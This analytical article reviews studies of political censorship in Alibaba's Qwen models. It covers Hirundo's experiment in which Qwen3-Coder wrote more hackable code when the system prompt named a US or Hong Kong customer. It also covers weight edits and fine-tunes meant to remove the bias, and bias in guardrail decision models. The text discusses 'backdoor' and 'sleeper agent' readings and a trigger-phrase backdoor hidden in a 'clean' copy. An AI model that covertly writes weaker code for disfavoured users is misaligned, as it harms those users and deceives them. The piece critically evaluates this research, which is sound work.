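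There is strong evidence that Qwen has this problem, and much of it comes from people with no commercial interest in it. In February 2026 two researchers published a study in the journal PNAS Nexus comparing how Chinese and other models answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Every model refused more often when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English, but the language mattered less than whether the model itself was Chinese. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models also tend to give positive information on anything related to China.

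The evidence that the fix works is weaker, because Hirundo both wrote and ran the test. An uncensored answer can also be wrong, so the 2.8% figure does not measure how often the altered model is right.

### The Qwen3-Coder experiment

Luria's October study examined whether a Chinese model writes less secure software for customers the Chinese government dislikes. This would be harder to notice than a chatbot avoiding a question, which users can often see.

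Two security teams had already reported signs of this. Luria cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that mentioning Tibet in the request raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It kept the task the same but varied a phrase in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model in advance, using 27 phrases that each combined a type of organisation with a country or client. By Luria's account, three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told the code was for the US government. Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's coding model, had the largest increase, at 130%.

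Hirundo used the same design with a stricter measure. It asked Qwen3-Coder to write a web service with user accounts, where each user can save a secret. Hirundo took the task from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each finished app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo counted an app as hackable only if at least one attack worked.

The requests differed only in the customer named in the system prompt. Hirundo generated 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese defence contractor and 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group. It generated another 380 with neutral prompts, half naming no customer and half naming a football fan club that wanted a website. For 210 more apps, it added an instruction to write secure code. Hirundo then repeated everything with a Westernized version of the model, for a total of 2,320 apps.

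The original model produced three notable gaps:

| Measure | Customers compared | Rates | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable | US contractor and Chinese contractor | 70% and 59% | 19% |
| Any user can read everyone's secrets | Hong Kong group and neutral customers | Nearly half and about a third | 28% |
| Hackable, with the security instruction | US contractor and neutral customers | 74% and 59% | 27% |

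Luria's summary gives only the relative increases. The main one, 19%, is a gap of 11 percentage points. The model wrote 70 hackable apps per hundred for the American contractor and 59 per hundred for the Chinese one. Both rates were high enough that any customer should have checked the code before using it.

The actual Hong Kong rates must be closer together than the rounded figures of a half and a third, at something like 46% and 36%, since going from a third to a half would be an increase of 50%.

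According to anoni.net, Hirundo's statistical tests found that none of the three gaps was likely to be due to chance, but their sizes are still uncertain. If the 70% and 59% are shares of all 190 apps for each contractor, a standard calculation puts the true gap between about 1 and 21 percentage points.

After Westernization, none of the three gaps was statistically significant. The share of censored or party-aligned answers on CCPC-500 fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. On ten other programming tasks, the altered model built working apps about as often as the original.

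### Does political alignment cause the weaker code?

Luria writes that the experiment proves the vulnerability is in the weights, which is true almost by definition. When someone runs a model on their own hardware, its output depends on the weights, the prompt, the software settings and chance. Hirundo kept the settings the same and generated many apps to average out the effect of chance, so any consistent difference between customers had to come from how the weights respond to the customer's name. The finding would be more informative for a model used through a company's online service, where the company can add filters or hidden instructions.

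The claim that CCP alignment causes the weaker code is new. Hirundo's evidence is that the gaps closed when it removed the alignment. This is stronger than a correlation, because Hirundo changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. But the change to the weights may have done more than Hirundo intended, such as making the model less sensitive to any mention of a country or customer. The gaps would then close whether or not politics had caused them. Hirundo could separate these explanations by making an equally large change unrelated to China. If the gaps closed after that too, political alignment would be a poor explanation.

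One result in the study's appendix complicates Luria's account. The altered model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the effect having moved from the customer's country to its type of organisation. That may be right, but type of organisation could then also explain some of the original gaps. It can't explain the main gap, because both customers were defence contractors. It could explain the Hong Kong gap, because Hirundo compared a campaigning group with a football fan club and an unnamed customer. A democracy group in a country that Beijing has no dispute with would have been a better comparison.

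Luria's statement that all three gaps "disappeared" is also too strong, because with 190 apps per customer, a remaining gap of five points would usually not be statistically significant.

The choice of task is a more serious problem. Hirundo first tried 11 tasks with a small number of apps each, and picked the one with the clearest gap. Small samples vary a lot by chance, so the largest of 11 gaps is likely to be an overestimate. Even if the customer's name made no difference, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one of 11 independent tests passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Hirundo could have solved this for the chosen task by generating fresh apps after choosing it. The final numbers are large enough that it may well have done so, but anoni.net's account leaves this unclear. Either way, the result would not apply to the other ten tasks.

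Hirundo also tested only one model, a fairly small one, and chose the American and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases. Alibaba has since published a Qwen4 model on Qwen's Hugging Face page.

The study provides no evidence of intent, as Hirundo acknowledges in the appendix. But in the main text, Luria describes the earlier findings as evidence of "backdoors" and compares the model to a "sleeper agent", a term for a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. Most readers would take both terms to mean that someone planted the flaw. The flaw could equally be a side effect of training the model to be unhelpful on sensitive topics, if some of that unhelpfulness spread to code.

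anoni.net had found no outside replication by 1 November and no response from the Qwen team, and there is no sign of either since. A replication would be fairly easy, because BaxBench and both versions of the model are public.

### Schneier's question

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, quoted Luria's summary on his blog on 26 October, in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model* (2026). He called the research interesting and said he "would like more details on how the bias was removed."

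Luria replied in the comments that afternoon. He referred readers to Hirundo's earlier post on Qwen and said that Hirundo had worked on the model's geopolitical bias and had not unlearned anything related to coding. This is important to his argument because, if Hirundo had trained the model to write safer code for Americans, the closing of the gaps would not be evidence about political alignment. Schneier's question matters for the same reason, since an outsider needs to know the method to judge how narrow the change was.

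Other commenters on Schneier's post were more suspicious. One asked who would tell a model who the end user is. Developers sometimes do, and a coding assistant may also find a company's name in the files it reads. But Hirundo put the name in the system prompt, where it probably has more influence.

The same commenter pointed out that an attacker could make the same pitch as Hirundo, warning people that a popular model is compromised and then offering them a "clean" copy containing a backdoor. There is no reason to suspect Hirundo of this, but a customer who distrusts Alibaba's weights has to trust Hirundo's instead, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase.

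### Patches for 17 decision models

Hirundo next worked on decision models, small models that other AI systems use to determine what they may answer, search for or do. A company might use one to score every request to its chatbot and block those that score too high. Many popular decision models are built on Qwen. On 29 November Leybovich, Hirundo's technology chief, announced patched versions of 17 of them. The originals had been downloaded about 1.2 million times in the previous 30 days.

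Hirundo measured the models' bias with 496 pairs of requests, each pairing a request about China with a similar one about an event, person or group elsewhere. The model rates how much each request deserves restriction, out of 100. If it gives the request about China 60 and the other 44, the gap is 16. An unbiased model's gaps should average about zero.

| Model | Maker | Qwen model underneath | Gap before | Gap after |
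|---|---|---|---|---|
| joey-1 | Base Labs | Qwen3.5-2B | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| StartLux-Decision 2B (v1.1, Instant) | StartLux Labs | Qwen3.5-2B | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| elephant-1 | Base Labs | Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| clef-flash | Cloudflare | Qwen3.5-9B | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 | Perplexity | Qwen3.8-27B | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| AutoTrust-Decider-Pro-27B | AutoTrust | Qwen3.8-27B | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| d3 | vLLM Semantic Router | Qwen3.8-27B | 23.1 | 9.7 |

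The gap fell by 46% to 82% on 16 of the models. Leybovich gives no percentage for joey-1, which had almost no bias to begin with. On a typical model, the gap shrank in more than 400 of the 496 pairs and grew in 30 to 50. Accuracy on a separate public benchmark hardly changed.

This is better evidence than the coding study, because the effect is large and appears in models from eight makers. Hirundo wrote the pairs and ran the test, but it has published the pairs, so others can check whether the two requests in each are comparable, which they may not always be. Google's decision model, which is not built on Qwen, has a gap of 5.1, while OpenAI's has a gap of −0.2.

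Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen, not to the makers' own data. The patch changes only the Qwen part of each model, so its success suggests much of the bias is there. But joey-1 and the small StartLux model use the same Qwen model and started at 1.3 and 11.0, so the makers' own training or settings must matter a great deal. Base Labs apparently avoided nearly all of the bias in joey-1 without Hirundo's help.

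### Arete-27B, a different approach

Other companies are also altering Qwen. Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October with what it calls a "targeted weight edit". A week later, Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) described a version of the same model that Nous had fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples. Nous used another model, Inkling, as a teacher.

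Nous Research tested Arete on 803 prompts about subjects such as free expression, surveillance, democracy and the environment. For each prompt, it took two to four facts from a published source. A separate AI model, Grok 4.7, checked whether Arete's answer stated, missed or contradicted each fact, and whether the answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own. To count an answer as propaganda, Grok had to quote the offending phrase.

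The share of answers with propaganda fell from 22% to 0.9%, and the average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. Inkling, Arete's teacher model, scored 3.96, so Arete closed about 40% of the gap. An answer that contradicts even one of the facts scores zero, so the average would rise even if Arete had learned no new facts and had merely stopped contradicting those it had already learned.

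The companies' starting figures differ widely:

| Company | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | CCPC-500 | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | CCPC-500 | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | 803 prompts from English-language sources | 22% | 0.9% |

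Interpretic AI and Nous tested the same original model and got 86.7% and 22%. Interpretic asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and its figure is the share of answers that were censored. Nous covered a wider range of subjects and counted only propaganda, so a plain refusal lowered the factual score but not the propaganda score. Hirundo's 89.8% also depends heavily on which questions it chose, and its larger percentage drop does not show that unlearning works better than fine-tuning.

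Nous is more open than Hirundo about replacing one outlook with another. It says that it trained Arete to "reinforce Western values", while Luria describes Westernization as removing something. But a model without CCP alignment must still give some answer about Taiwan, and the product's name suggests that Hirundo expects a Western one. In 2025, Holger Mueller asked who decides what a model should unlearn, and his question applies more to this product than to anything Hirundo had sold before.

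Nous also published Arete's training data, its weights, the 803 prompts and the grading instructions, so others can see what Nous taught the model and repeat the test. They could run it on Hirundo's Westernized Qwen3-Coder, which would give Westernization its first result on questions that Hirundo did not write.
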